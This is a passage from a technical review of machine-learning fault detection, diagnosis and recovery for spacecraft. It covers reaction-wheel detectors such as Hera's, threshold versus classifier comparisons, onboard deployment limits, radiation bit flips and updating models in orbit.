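| Sticking bearing | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Failed wheel-speed sensor | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Biased current sensor | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Faulty gyroscope | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The sticking bearing and the biased current sensor have the same signature, so more data from these three comparisons would not distinguish them. A temperature sensor could, because friction warms the bearing. The method also needs models accurate enough that small residuals can indicate a fault rather than model error, and running them uses some of the on-board computer's capacity.

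A supervised classifier instead learns the signatures from labelled examples, which usually come from a simulator. Abdel Aziz and colleagues simulated three wheels and trained five kinds of classifier to identify which wheel was faulty and whether the fault concerned voltage, current or temperature. They note that many earlier studies assumed only one wheel could be faulty at a time.

*Deep Learning Fault Protection Applied to Spacecraft Attitude Determination and Control* (Mansell, 2020) combines detectors trained on healthy data with a classifier trained on simulated faults. The detectors flag anomalies in the telemetry. The classifier, an LSTM network, learns to diagnose each fault from the sequence of flags it raises in simulation. Mansell validated the method on data from LightSail 2, a satellite propelled by sunlight. The detectors need no examples of real faults, but the diagnosis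 depends on how well the simulator reproduces the way a fault spreads.

Engineers can also write down their knowledge of causes and effects directly. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as loss of power, and connects it through AND and OR gates to the smaller events that could cause it. *Reliability-Based Fault Analysis and Modeling of Satellite Electrical Power Subsystems* (2025) notes that an expert has to build the tree for each system. Operators can follow the tree's reasoning, but they cannot use it to identify a cause that the expert left out.

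Manca, Campagna and colleagues (2023), in *Toward comprehensive AI-based onboard FDIR*, combine learned detection with written knowledge. Their design, from the Italian company AIKO, has two parts:

- The sensing service uses a neural network trained on healthy telemetry to forecast the next values, and raises an alert when the errors look anomalous.
- The reasoning service checks whether the alert is a false alarm, infers the most likely causes from a knowledge base and suggests a recovery action.

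The satellite can apply the suggestion immediately or send it to the ground for approval. AIKO ran the software on an accelerator chip and tested it on data from a real mission and from a flatsat, a satellite's equipment connected on a bench. Because the detector is separate from the rules that link causes to recovery actions, engineers can retrain it without changing those rules. The separation also provides a second chance to catch a false alarm before the satellite responds.

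### Finding the fault inside an autoencoder

Capelli and colleagues' reaction-wheel detector, introduced earlier, produces one anomaly score for 16 channels. In April 2026 the team, from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA, published a method for getting more information from the same network. When the score crosses the threshold, the method turns the activity in the layer that produces the autoencoder's code into a short list of probabilities called a peephole.

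The method begins by reducing the layer's input to 50 numbers. The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights and adds constants, which together can be written as a single matrix A acting on x with a 1 appended. A singular value decomposition

A = PΣQᵀ

ranks the directions in the input by how strongly the layer responds to them. Capelli and colleagues keep the 50 strongest, the columns of Q′, and calculate

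v = Q′ᵀ[x; 1]

They then standardise v and describe its distribution with 50 overlapping Gaussian clusters. The degree to which a window belongs to cluster j is

dⱼ = γⱼ(v) / Σₖ γₖ(v)

where γⱼ(v) is the weighted probability density of cluster j at v.

The last step connects clusters to labels that people understand, either the five fault types or the four wheels. A table U records the share of labelled examples in each cluster that carry each label, and the peephole is

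p = Ud

Suppose a window belongs 70 percent to a cluster in which 80 percent of examples are offsets, and 30 percent to a cluster in which 10 percent of examples are offsets. The probability of an offset is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

This adds little computation and no second neural network, so engineers can inspect each step. However, U still requires labelled faults. The probabilities always add up to 1, so for a new kind of fault, all the probability will be divided among the known labels.

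The labelled faults were the same synthetic ones that Capelli and colleagues used to test detection. Detection was almost perfect with the threshold set to keep the false-positive rate below 0.001, but identification was much less reliable.

| What the peephole had to identify | Fault in all 16 channels | Fault in one wheel's channels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault | Mostly correct, but frequency changes overlapped with noise and steps | Less distinct, with noise overlapping with frequency changes and offsets with steps |
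| Faulty wheel | Not applicable | Clear for spikes and noise, but strongly biased towards the first wheel for the other types |

Capelli and colleagues attribute the preference for the first wheel to the trained autoencoder, and they list exposing such a bias as one benefit of the method. The bias is a serious problem for recovery because a sudden increase in friction would look more like a step or an offset than like noise, so the detector could detect the fault while the peephole still pointed to the wrong wheel.

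The method was also applied to one real anomaly that experts had found in the telemetry. The peepholes suggested an offset or a step, which matched the recorded signals. One event is not enough to estimate how often the method would be right about real faults.

### Thresholds and classifiers compared

Crotti and Colagrossi compared learned classifiers with thresholds in a simulator of a small satellite at an altitude of about 700 kilometres. They monitored a gyroscope, a Sun sensor, a magnetometer and the output of the actuators that turn the satellite. They injected six faults into these signals: bias, drift, erratic noise, spikes, a stuck value and loss of data.

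The thresholds used each signal's value and running variance. The classifiers were five small neural networks and four support vector machines, which place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The classifiers received 26 statistics from each 20-second window, such as the mean, standard deviation and energy in different frequency bands.

| Task | Thresholds | Learned classifiers |
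|---|---|---|
| Sort signals into healthy, stuck, missing or otherwise anomalous | 93.75% correct in almost every test | 73.1–97.0% correct |
| Name the type of a known fault | Not tested | 95.8–100% correct |

The thresholds usually did best on the sorting task, even though they missed every drift, because a slow drift hardly changes the variance. Drifts made up a quarter of the anomalous class, which was itself a quarter of the data, so missing them all lowered the score by 6.25 percentage points. The thresholds would have scored lower on a dataset with more drifts. Crotti and Colagrossi also tuned the thresholds for faults they had injected themselves, and they acknowledge that this raised the detection rate.

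The classifiers did better at naming faults than at sorting signals, but naming was the easier task. Every signal in the naming test was already known to be faulty, and thresholds handled stuck and missing signals. Each classifier also monitored a single unit, so it did not have to identify which unit was faulty. The test sets were small, with about 67 signals for sorting and 48 for naming, so the lowest naming score, 95.8 percent, corresponds to only two mistakes.

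Crotti and Colagrossi recommend using thresholds to raise the alarm and then a classifier to identify the fault. In one simulated turn, the magnetometer became noisy after 44 seconds. The thresholds raised an alarm almost immediately and started the classifier, which first reported spikes and then settled on erratic noise at 46 seconds. Recovery software that acted on the first diagnosis would have responded to the wrong fault, so a diagnosis needs a confirmation time, just as an alarm does.

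Another simulation shows that the channel raising the alarm may not belong to the faulty unit. The actuators began to drift, and the threshold checks on them did not trigger until the fault ended. A neural network monitoring the satellite's estimated rotation rates detected the drift within seconds. The gyroscope supplies much of that estimate, so a rule to replace the unit behind the alarming channel could have replaced a healthy gyroscope. The network's alarm could be traced to the actuators only because the network had been trained solely for actuator drift.

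### Diagnosing slow wear

A slowly developing fault leaves more time for diagnosis if the detector notices it early. In *AI-Based On-Board Reconfigurable FDIR and Lifetime Prediction for Constellations*, Brighenti and Caudepon (2024) tested this for ESA using CLUE, diagnostic software that the Italian company SATE had developed for vehicles and energy systems. The German satellite manufacturer OHB supplied simulated telemetry for reaction wheels with worn bearings, failed temperature sensors or electronics that commanded the wrong torque.

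CLUE calculates a health index from 100 (fully healthy) to 0 (critical), identifies the most likely cause and estimates how long the unit will last.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faulty orbits that raised an alert | 98.2% |
| Healthy orbits correctly recognised | 90.5% |
| Alerts assigned to the correct type of fault | 99.6% |
| Warning before failure or the conventional alert, for slow bearing wear | 15 to 50 days |
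| Average accuracy of the remaining-life estimate | 77% |

A warning of several weeks would let operators replace a wheel between important manoeuvres. The range comes from six simulated 90-day cases. The diagnostic accuracy is also impressive, but CLUE only had to choose among the few fault types it had been configured to recognise.

The false-alarm rate on healthy orbits is more worrying. Brighenti and Caudepon report that only 1.5 percent of alerts were false, but that share is low only because the test contained roughly six faulty orbits for every healthy one. In service, almost every orbit is healthy. A satellite in low Earth orbit completes about 15 orbits a day, so at the measured rate the detector would raise about 1.4 false alerts a day. If one orbit in a thousand were faulty, only about 1 percent of alerts would be real. A persistence rule might reduce false alerts considerably,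 since bearings wear slowly enough to allow time for confirmation.

The remaining-life estimate just missed its target of 80 percent, and Brighenti and Caudepon want real end-of-life data to improve it. CLUE can also flag operating conditions unlike those in its training data, so operators know when the diagnosis may be unreliable.

### Choosing a recovery action

The simplest way to act on a diagnosis is to look up the response in a fixed table, as conventional FDIR does. The model only determines which row applies. A plain table ignores uncertainty, so a bearing fault with a probability of 55 percent triggers the same response as one with a probability of 99 percent.

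Software can instead rank the possible actions by their expected loss. For action a, this is

L(a) = Σ P(f) × ℓ(a, f)

where P(f) is the probability of fault f and ℓ(a, f) is the loss if the satellite takes action a when f is the real fault. Mansell uses decision theory of this general kind to turn a diagnosis into a recovery action. The ranking can go to an operator as advice, or the satellite can carry out the best action itself.

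Language models can help operators find the evidence behind a suggestion. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) proposes a system that searches technical documents for likely causes of a fault and maintenance advice, work that response teams otherwise do by hand. In an example with an open circuit in one electrical load, an ordinary language model lists general possibilities such as a broken connection. The proposed system also cites an earlier root-cause report and a NASA document, which operators can check.

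### When the software blames the wrong unit

Suppose a satellite has four reaction wheels and needs only three. The speed sensor on one wheel fails, and its reading drops from 2,750 to 1,250 rpm. The wheel still turns at 2,750 rpm and draws 0.65 amperes. The attitude controller does not use the speed reading, so the satellite continues to point correctly.

The detector raises an alarm because the current is too high for the reported speed. The classifier has learned to recognise sticking bearings but not failed speed sensors, so it reports a sticking bearing. The satellite then switches off the wheel, as the fixed table specifies for that fault.

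The satellite has now lost a healthy wheel and has no spare. As that wheel runs down, the others must absorb its momentum, which may disturb pointing. If another wheel fails before operators discover the mistake, the remaining two cannot control all three axes. Operators may not discover it quickly, because the alarm stops once the software no longer monitors the wheel, so the recovery seems to have worked.

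A check against the satellite's rotation would have prevented this. If the wheel has a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg m² and the satellite has one of 500 kg m² about the same axis, a real drop of 1,500 rpm (157 radians per second) would turn the satellite at

0.01 × 157 / 500 = 0.0031 radians per second

or about 0.18 degrees per second, unless the other wheels compensated. The gyroscopes show no such rotation and the other wheels have not changed speed, so the wheel cannot have slowed down.

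A classifier that covers both faults might still, for example, give a probability of 70 percent for the bearing and 30 percent for the sensor. The losses in the table are invented. Each is the number of hours of observation that a better choice would have saved.

| Action | Loss if the bearing is sticking | Loss if the sensor has failed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the wheel | 0 | 60 | 18 |
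| Keep using the wheel | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Pause to test the wheel, then act | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the satellite has to act at once, switching off the wheel is the better choice, even though it is wrong three times in ten. Testing first is far better if there is time for a reliable test, such as commanding a small change in wheel speed and checking whether the satellite turns.

People can make the same mistake. In June 1998, operators were trying to recover the solar observatory SOHO from an emergency mode. One gyroscope read zero because it was not spinning, but they thought the reading was normal. A second gyroscope showed a rotation, so they judged that one faulty and switched it off. The satellite lost attitude control and then contact with Earth. ESA (1998) reports that the investigation board found no anomalies on the satellite and attributed the loss to errors made on the ground.

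### Learned recovery outside the simulator

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed table with a policy, a function that chooses an action from the satellite's current state. The policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise the expected total reward

J = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The reward might be high for accurate pointing and low for an empty battery.

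Much of the work on faults concerns keeping control of a satellite with a damaged actuator. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, describe a common model of such damage, which for one axis is

u = (1 − e)u꜀ + b

where u꜀ is the commanded torque, u is the torque the satellite actually receives, e is the share of effectiveness lost and b is a constant or changing bias. Some policies receive estimates of e and b from a separate diagnostic model, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong command. Others receive no diagnosis and learn to compensate from the satellite's motion alone. They cannot be misled by a wrong diagnosis, but operators still have to find the damaged unit.

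*Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller trained to keep a satellite stable when a reaction wheel fails. The faults were simulated, as in most work in the field. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for all kinds of spacecraft tasks and sorted them by how researchers tested each system.

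| Main type of test | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |
| Simulation with randomised or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Embedded processor or flight software | 2 |
| Control hardware connected to a simulation | 5 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| In orbit | 3 |

The three papers on tests in orbit describe only two demonstrations. On the small satellite InnoCube, a learned controller commanded the reaction wheels and met its target of one degree per axis in all seven repeated pointing manoeuvres, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. The other demonstration used Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Its first attempt to dock triggered a safe recovery, and an operator had to start the second, which succeeded. These tests show that learned policies can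 control real spacecraft, but neither tested recovery from a faulty unit.

In *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Whitney and Melville (2025) came closer to testing recovery decisions. They trained a policy to keep a small satellite operating by choosing between drifting, turning its solar panels towards the Sun and slowing its reaction wheels. The reward depended on how long the simulated satellite survived. They then ran the policy on the real satellite using live telemetry, but did not let it send commands.

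The policy was not ready to be given that authority, because in ground tests its choices looked random even in obvious situations, such as a nearly empty battery. Whitney and Melville made the simulation harder by giving the satellite a smaller battery and lowering the wheels' speed limit, but the policy then chose to drift whatever the inputs. The simulated satellite also slowed its wheels with thrusters, while the real one had no thrusters and used magnetic coils.

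After launch, the developers found that the software was putting wheel speeds in the wrong input columns and that some units of measurement differed from those in the simulation. They began matching inputs by name instead of position and building the units into the code. These errors did not endanger the satellite because the policy could not send commands.

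## Running a detector on board the satellite

A detector on board can read every measurement as soon as the sensors produce it, without waiting for the next contact with the ground. How much this helps depends on the mission. During the asteroid probe Hera's long flight, its control team was usually in contact with the spacecraft twice a week, according to ESA's *Cruise Control* (2026), so a fault could go unseen for three or four days. The signal's travel time added much less delay. It was nearly eight minutes each way when operators upgraded Hera's software in 2026, according to ESA's *Deep space software upgrade for Hera’s asteroid visit*.

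An onboard detector can also select which telemetry to send. *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that small satellites increasingly produce more telemetry than they can continuously transmit or people can inspect. Twelve channels with a reading every 16 seconds, like those from Hera's reaction wheels, produce about 227,000 values between two contacts. A detector that examines 36 readings from each channel could send an alarm and the 432 values it was based on at the start of the next contact.

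### What the satellite's computer allows

Goetze and colleagues estimate that space-qualified systems have a tenth to a hundredth of the processing power, memory and storage of comparable systems on Earth, partly because radiation hardening often requires older chip technology. Hera's detector has to run on one core of a LEON3, a radiation-tolerant processor, without an operating system and without interfering with the main flight software.

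Flight software usually runs in a repeating cycle with a fixed time slot for each task, so that urgent jobs such as attitude control always get processor time. If a detector needs 75 milliseconds but has a slot of only 5 milliseconds in every 100, it needs 15 cycles, or 1.5 seconds, to finish. That is fast enough for a reaction wheel, but engineers have to plan for the longest run rather than the average. For example, a CubeSat detector from the University of Luxembourg queues readings until a temperature changes and then processes them all together, and its queue once reached 133 readings.

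Flight software also tends to reserve all its memory when it starts, because a request for more could fail years into the mission. Developers must therefore fix the size of the model and its input window in advance.

A separate processor keeps the detector from competing with the flight software, but it adds mass and uses power. Designers must also choose between speed and radiation tolerance. Aiko (2023) compared two such arrangements for its health-monitoring software. A Jetson Nano, a small commercial computer, could run the whole system but was not radiation-tolerant. A graphics processor designed for space chips had high radiation tolerance but less computing power, and ran only the neural networks.

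### From a trained model to flight code

Engineers usually train a model on a large computer and then make it smaller. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Removing individual weights saves little time unless the software can skip the resulting zeros, so engineers often remove whole filters or layers instead.

Goetze and colleagues searched for smaller networks from the start. They trained more than 50 configurations for each of three detection methods and looked for the best compromise between prediction error and the number of multiplications. The table shows the result for their forecasting detector. Its high score on ESA data is partly due to lenient scoring rules.

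| | Original | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.927 | 0.888 |
| Precision | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 72.3% | 61.6% |
| Multiply-add operations | 56.7 million | 0.35 million |
| Working memory | 2,043 KB | 59 KB |
| Storage | 1,294 KB | 166 KB |

If each operation takes ten clock cycles on a 200 MHz processor, the calculation time falls from 2.8 seconds to 18 milliseconds. However, the detector misses 38 percent of events, up from 28 percent, and the F0.5 score understates this loss because it favours precision. The direct classifier's recall fell further, from 36.9 to 16.9 percent. The memory figures come from profiling software, not from a spacecraft computer, and the forecasting detector's threshold needs further computation.

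Quantisation stores each weight as a small integer q and a shared scale s, so that

w ≈ sq

With 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 and s = 0.02, a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02 and one of 0.009 becomes 0. The model takes up less space, but rounding changes its output. This can be a particular problem for autoencoders, because rounding errors in the rebuilt signal add to the anomaly score even when the satellite is healthy.

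The benefit of eight-bit quantisation depends on the processor. *AI FDIR* (Harwot, 2023) describes the technology company Huld's work on Hera's detector. Quantisation made the model 19.4 KB smaller but the code 8.2 KB larger, and changed predictions by an average of 4.35 percent. It did not speed up multiplication, because the LEON3 processor multiplies integers and decimal numbers equally fast.

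Airbus Defence and Space tested quantised autoencoders on the faults introduced earlier in this report, with mixed results. In *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System*, Koch, Krstova and colleagues first tested an autoencoder on the Earth-sensor errors caused by cold air. Quantisation reduced its accuracy from 82.5 to 58.9 percent on a test set in which about half the samples were anomalous. The share of healthy samples it flagged rose from 10 to 56 percent. Training the model with simulated rounding raised accuracy only to 66.1 percent, and the model still flagged a third of healthy samples. A larger autoencoder for simulated meteoroid damage to a solar array kept its accuracy of 99.9 percent after quantisation.

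The next step is to convert the model into a form the flight computer can run. Researchers usually write models in Python, which needs far more supporting software than a flight computer has room for. Huld considered several tools that translate models into C or C++, and rejected translating them by hand because every change to the network would require redoing the work. The company chose TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, a small program that reads a model from a data file and runs it.

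That tool did not support the LEON3's byte order. The LEON3 stores the most significant byte of a number first, while most desktop computers store it last. The four-byte integer 1 becomes 16,777,216 if its bytes are read in the wrong order. Huld reorders the affected bytes on the ground, so the conversion takes no time on board.

Engineers then have to run the model on the target processor and compare its output with the original model's. Harwot warns that rounding and differences between software versions usually make an exact match impossible, so engineers need to decide in advance how much difference is acceptable. When Koch and colleagues imported a forecasting network for the overheating antenna into the development software, it kept its 92.3 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 81.0 percent on the accelerator in their own system. They suspect that another part of the hardware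 was interfering with its memory.

### The Hera reaction-wheel detector

Huld and ESA started work before Hera had flown, so they developed early versions of the detector with telemetry from the Mars Express and XMM-Newton spacecraft. *Embedded AI-based FDIR system for HERA mission* (Voldřich, 2024) describes a two-stage detector. First, a Siamese autoencoder, trained as two identical copies of a network on pairs of true and false examples, turns each window of telemetry into a short code. A nearest-neighbour search then compares this code with 10,000 stored ones.

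This detector had a precision and recall of 0.995 on artificial anomalies. An ordinary autoencoder with the same search had a precision of 0.840 and a recall of 0.808. The comparison probably favours the Siamese network, because its training requires artificial anomalies, while an ordinary autoencoder can learn from healthy data alone.

In October 2025, Voldrich and colleagues presented a version trained on Hera's own telemetry. The data covered the first four months of flight, from October 2024 to February 2025, with a reading every 16 seconds. It included the current, torque, speed and two temperatures of each of the four wheels. The team left out the temperatures because they were influenced by outside conditions and correlated strongly with current and torque, and because one was missing for the first month. That left three variables for each wheel, or 12 channels.

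The detector uses every fortieth reading, one every 640 seconds, and examines 36 at a time, a window of 6.4 hours. The team tried other window lengths, and 36 readings worked best. Such a long window suits gradual changes, but sampling this sparsely gives up much of the benefit of having full-rate data on board, because a disturbance that lasts a few minutes can fall between two readings.

#### Commanded spikes

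Ordinary commands cause spikes in the wheel telemetry, but the 12 channels do not include the commands themselves. Harwot pointed out that adding telecommands would give the model data on what should happen, but would require very complex development and accurate timing.

Voldrich and colleagues instead trained the model in rounds to reduce false alarms from the spikes. They ran an initial model on all the healthy data, found the windows with the highest scores and included those more often when they retrained it. If 1 percent of windows contain commanded spikes and the training program selects them ten times as often as other windows, they make up about 9 percent of the examples, which pushes the model more strongly towards treating them as normal. The method works only if the data are healthy, because it would also train the model to treat a hidden fault as normal.

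#### Deep SVDD or a Siamese network

The Siamese network remained the best two-stage detector on Hera data, and a variant of Deep SVDD was the best single-stage detector. The team moved to the single-stage approach for reasons other than accuracy. It can learn without artificial anomalies, and all of its parts train towards the same goal. Engineers can also trace how each input affects the score, which is difficult when a separate search follows the network.

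The Hera data contained no real anomalies, so the team tested Deep SVDD by adding a linear trend or random noise to one or two variables. Anomalies in two variables were usually easier to detect, and noise in a single variable was the hardest. Overall accuracy was high, but mainly because healthy samples far outnumbered anomalous ones. As with other tests on synthetic faults, the results may not hold for a real bearing fault.

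#### The "reckless" and "cautious" rules

The software produces three outputs: the model's prediction, a conformal p-value and a confidence measure, which estimates how likely the prediction is to stay the same when the data vary slightly. Voldrich and colleagues considered other ways to estimate uncertainty, such as running several models, but found them too demanding. They also could not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, because TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers does not support it.

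Under the "reckless" rule, the software reports an anomaly only if both the model and the conformal test flag it. Under the "cautious" rule, it reports one if either flags it or if confidence is low. The team compared the rules on seven kinds of artificial anomaly, including spikes, drift, lost data and a broken correlation. The cautious rule missed fewer anomalies but raised more false alarms.

The names refer to the risk of missing a fault. If an alarm automatically switched off a wheel, the "reckless" rule would be safer for a healthy satellite. Agreement between the outputs is also weaker evidence if the conformal test uses the model's own anomaly score, because an error in the model then affects both.

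#### Memory, time and flight status

The 2024 version needed about 20 kB of working memory and 750 kB of storage on the LEON3. The stored codes for the nearest-neighbour search took up more than half of that storage. One prediction took 75 milliseconds, including 44 for the search. Deep SVDD needs no such search and runs faster. Its reported 15.78 KB of memory covers only the network's inputs and intermediate results, so the weights and program need additional memory.

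In October 2025, the team still listed running the detector on Hera's second processor core as a future improvement. ESA has since upgraded the spacecraft's software, and has also invited outside developers to run programs on Hera. The spacecraft began close inspections of its asteroid in November 2026 (ABC News, *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the wheel detector has run on board. The available results therefore come from ground tests, some of which used flight data.

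### Other detectors on real hardware

#### Airbus's accelerated system

Airbus built its detector as a separate co-processor that exchanges standard telemetry and command packets with the main computer. Koch and colleagues ran three models on it, using a programmable chip on a ground evaluation board. The models processed 0.5 to 6.9 megabytes of telemetry per second. At the lowest speed and with four bytes per value, the antenna model could check about 26 windows a second, far more than slow temperature changes require.

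The board drew about 5 watts at its peak, but running a model added no more than 0.32 watts to average power. Most of the energy therefore goes into keeping the board switched on. This could be a heavy load for a small satellite, which is a reason to run the model on the satellite's existing computer if it fits.

Slides from Airbus Defence and Space report more than 90 percent accuracy for the attitude-control case, but Koch and colleagues report 66.1 percent for the version adapted to the accelerator. The lower figure is the better guide to how this hardware could perform in service. A supervised model built to predict the same fault in advance did worse, with a recall of 6.3 percent.

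#### The Luxembourg CubeSat

In *Anomaly Detection Using Deep Learning Respecting the Resources on Board a CubeSat*, Horne, Mauw and colleagues placed a laboratory model of a satellite on a table that turned once every 90 minutes, lit it with two lamps to imitate sunlight, and recorded readings from nine temperature sensors. To create anomalies, they switched on the battery heater for 10 to 60 seconds. The heating was too weak for a simple temperature limit to detect.

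A small convolutional network predicts the next readings from the previous 150. Its inputs are the nine temperatures and the time since each last changed. The detector scores the network's prediction errors with the Mahalanobis distance, since plain distance gave no useful results. Horne and colleagues compared the detector with a rule that checks for temperature changes in all nine sensors within a short period. The totals below cover their ten experiments.

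| Detector | Anomalies found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 18 | 4 | 28 | 39% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Rule | 8 | 14 | 1 | 89% | 36% | 0.69 |

Horne and colleagues conclude that the network is better in almost all cases because it finds more anomalies, but the rule scores higher on F0.5, the metric ESA's benchmark uses. This comparison is approximate because they counted the two detectors' alarms differently. On a separate healthy recording, the network raised seven false alarms in 1,932 readings. That is at least 30 a day at their sampling rates of one reading every five or ten seconds.

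*Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib, 2026), a review, mentions scores of up to 100 percent for this detector. Those scores come from three experiments that each counted a single anomaly. Changes in room temperature also affected the results, and Horne and colleagues expect less of this noise in real orbital data.

On a typical CubeSat microcontroller, the detector used about 37 kB of extra working memory, 7 percent of the total, and 169 kB of extra storage. It processed each reading well before the next arrived. These figures are for the unquantised model, because quantisation made the detector perform poorly on the laboratory data.

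#### Prototypes for existing flight software

F Prime is an open-source flight software framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Lightweight Open Source On-Spacecraft Machine Learning With mlpack and F Prime* (2026) describes a detector that runs inside F Prime and uses kernel density estimation. The developers physically induced several anomalies on real hardware, and the prototype detected all of them. This shows that a detector can work within the framework, but it is little evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms during months of healthy operation.

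The method doesn't use a neural network, but a simple version must store its training readings. Ten thousand readings of ten channels each take 400 kB at four bytes per value, about as much as the stored codes in Hera's 2024 detector. Engineers can store fewer readings, but they risk leaving out a rare but healthy operating mode.

Another prototype targets the Columbus module of the International Space Station and uses a crew laptop, which has much more computing power than LEON3. ESA's *ORBIT-STAR* (2024) describes tests in a ground version of Columbus's software environment. The autoencoder detected large drifts that the fixed checks could not recognise, but it missed sensors stuck at a constant value if their redundant partners had similar readings. When two redundant sensors disagreed, it often reconstructed both readings as a value in between and flagged the healthy sensor too.

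#### Ground tests and flight tests

| Detector | Test platform | Detection result | Working memory | Time or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hera, 2024 version | LEON3 on the ground | Precision and recall of 0.995, artificial anomalies | 20 kB | 75 ms |
| Goetze and colleagues' optimised forecaster | Profiling software | F0.5 of 0.888, ESA data | 59 KB | Not measured |
| Airbus, three models | Ground evaluation board | Accuracy of 66.1%, 81.0% and 99.9% | Not stated | 0.5–6.9 MB/s |
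| Luxembourg CubeSat | Microcontroller on the ground | Precision of 39%, recall of 82% | 37 kB | Faster than data arrived |

The detection results in the table cannot be ranked because the faults and scoring rules differ. The memory figures are more informative because they show that small models can fit on modest flight hardware. Adding functions need not take much more memory. For example, the peephole method from Capelli and colleagues reuses the existing network's activity.

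When Koch and colleagues wrote their paper, the French space agency, CNES, was already testing a detector called Nostradamus in orbit on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite. It uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around healthy data. Koch and colleagues mention the test only briefly and give no detection results, so their account shows that a detector can run in orbit but not how well it finds faults there.

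### Radiation errors inside a model

A charged particle can flip a bit in memory, and the effect on a neural network depends on which bit it hits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction.

| Change to a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit bit flips | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit flips | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit flips | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

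For a typical weight, only 1 of the 32 bits causes a jump as large as the previous one. If the weight is stored as an 8-bit integer with a scale of 0.02, a single flip changes it by at most 2.56. Quantisation can therefore limit the damage from a flipped bit, although it makes the model less accurate when no bits have flipped.

A huge weight can cause a permanent alarm or prevent alarms altogether. If the calculation overflows, the score may become "not a number", a special value for undefined results. This value never counts as greater than the threshold, so the software never raises an alarm. Engineers can prevent this by treating an invalid score as a fault in the detector.

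The effect of a bit flip also depends on where the model stores that bit. A flip in one of the 10,000 codes stored by Hera's 2024 detector affects only windows that would have been close to that code, while a flip in the network's weights can affect every window. Many programmable chips, the kind used in Airbus's system, also store the layout of their circuits in memory, so a particle can change the calculation itself.

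Published results for the Hera, Airbus and Luxembourg detectors include no tests with flipped bits or radiation beams, so their detection scores apply to undamaged models. Engineers could measure the effect of damage by flipping bits in a model, running it on the same recorded telemetry and counting the extra false alarms and missed faults.

The usual protections for spacecraft memory also work for models. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit in each group of bits. Regular scrubbing repairs these errors before a second one occurs in the same group. The software can also calculate a checksum of the weights, compare it with the correct value and reload the model if they differ. Keeping three copies and taking a majority vote gives stronger protection but triples the storage, from 62 KB to 186 KB for the network in Hera's 2024 detector.

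Checksums do not protect intermediate results, which change with every window. The processor can run each calculation twice and compare the answers, but this doubles the computing time. A persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after three consecutive hits, also helps because an error in an intermediate result usually disappears in the next run. An error in a stored weight remains, so the rule would only delay the false alarm. Periodically running the detector on a stored window with a known score can reveal this damage.

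### Updating a model in orbit

A model may need updating as the satellite ages or if it was trained before launch on another spacecraft's data. The smallest update is a new threshold, which takes only a few bytes. The whole network in Hera's 2024 detector is small enough to send during a short ground contact. The software reads the model from a data file, so operators can in principle replace it without changing the program, provided the new model uses only mathematical operations already included on board. Huld left out unused operations, which reduced that part of the code from 718 to 124 KB.

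Training can stay on the ground. Fayyaz and colleagues describe a CubeSat system for detecting cyberattacks that is trained on the ground and receives periodic updates to its onboard software. According to ESA's *New Concepts for Onboard Software Development* (2025), SATE and OHB, who developed the wheel diagnostics described earlier, also divide the work between satellite and ground and allow for later reconfiguration. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported that it had sent a neural network to an orbiting CubeSat, where the network controlled the satellite's orientation. The test shows that operators can deliver a new model after launch, but it did not involve fault detection.

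Sending a larger model to a satellite can take too long. The Australian nanosatellite SpIRIT could receive only about 100 KB a day for all its equipment. Its cloud-detection network had 2.5 million weights, or about 10 MB, which would have taken 100 days to send even using the whole daily limit. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues therefore retrained part of the network on the satellite, as described in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*.

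The satellite kept the full images on board and sent down the model's scores with the time and place of each image. On the ground, the team labelled 128 images as cloudy or clear, mostly from weather records. They chose the ten images for which the model's output differed most from the weather data, and sent up only the labels. The satellite then retrained the last layer of the network on those ten images in five passes.

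The team compared the old and new models on 20 other images. The old model classified 2 correctly, or 8 after the team adjusted its threshold, and the new one 19. But 17 of the images were cloudy, so a model that labelled every image cloudy would have got 17 right. Also, 16 of the 20 labels came from weather records. Spacecraft problems then ended the mission before the team could recover more results.

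The model also changed in a puzzling direction. All ten training images were clear, which should have made it more likely to classify images as clear, but after the update it classified 18 of the 20 test images as cloudy, up from 3. The demonstration shows that a satellite can retrain a model in orbit, but it is weak evidence that the method reliably improves one.

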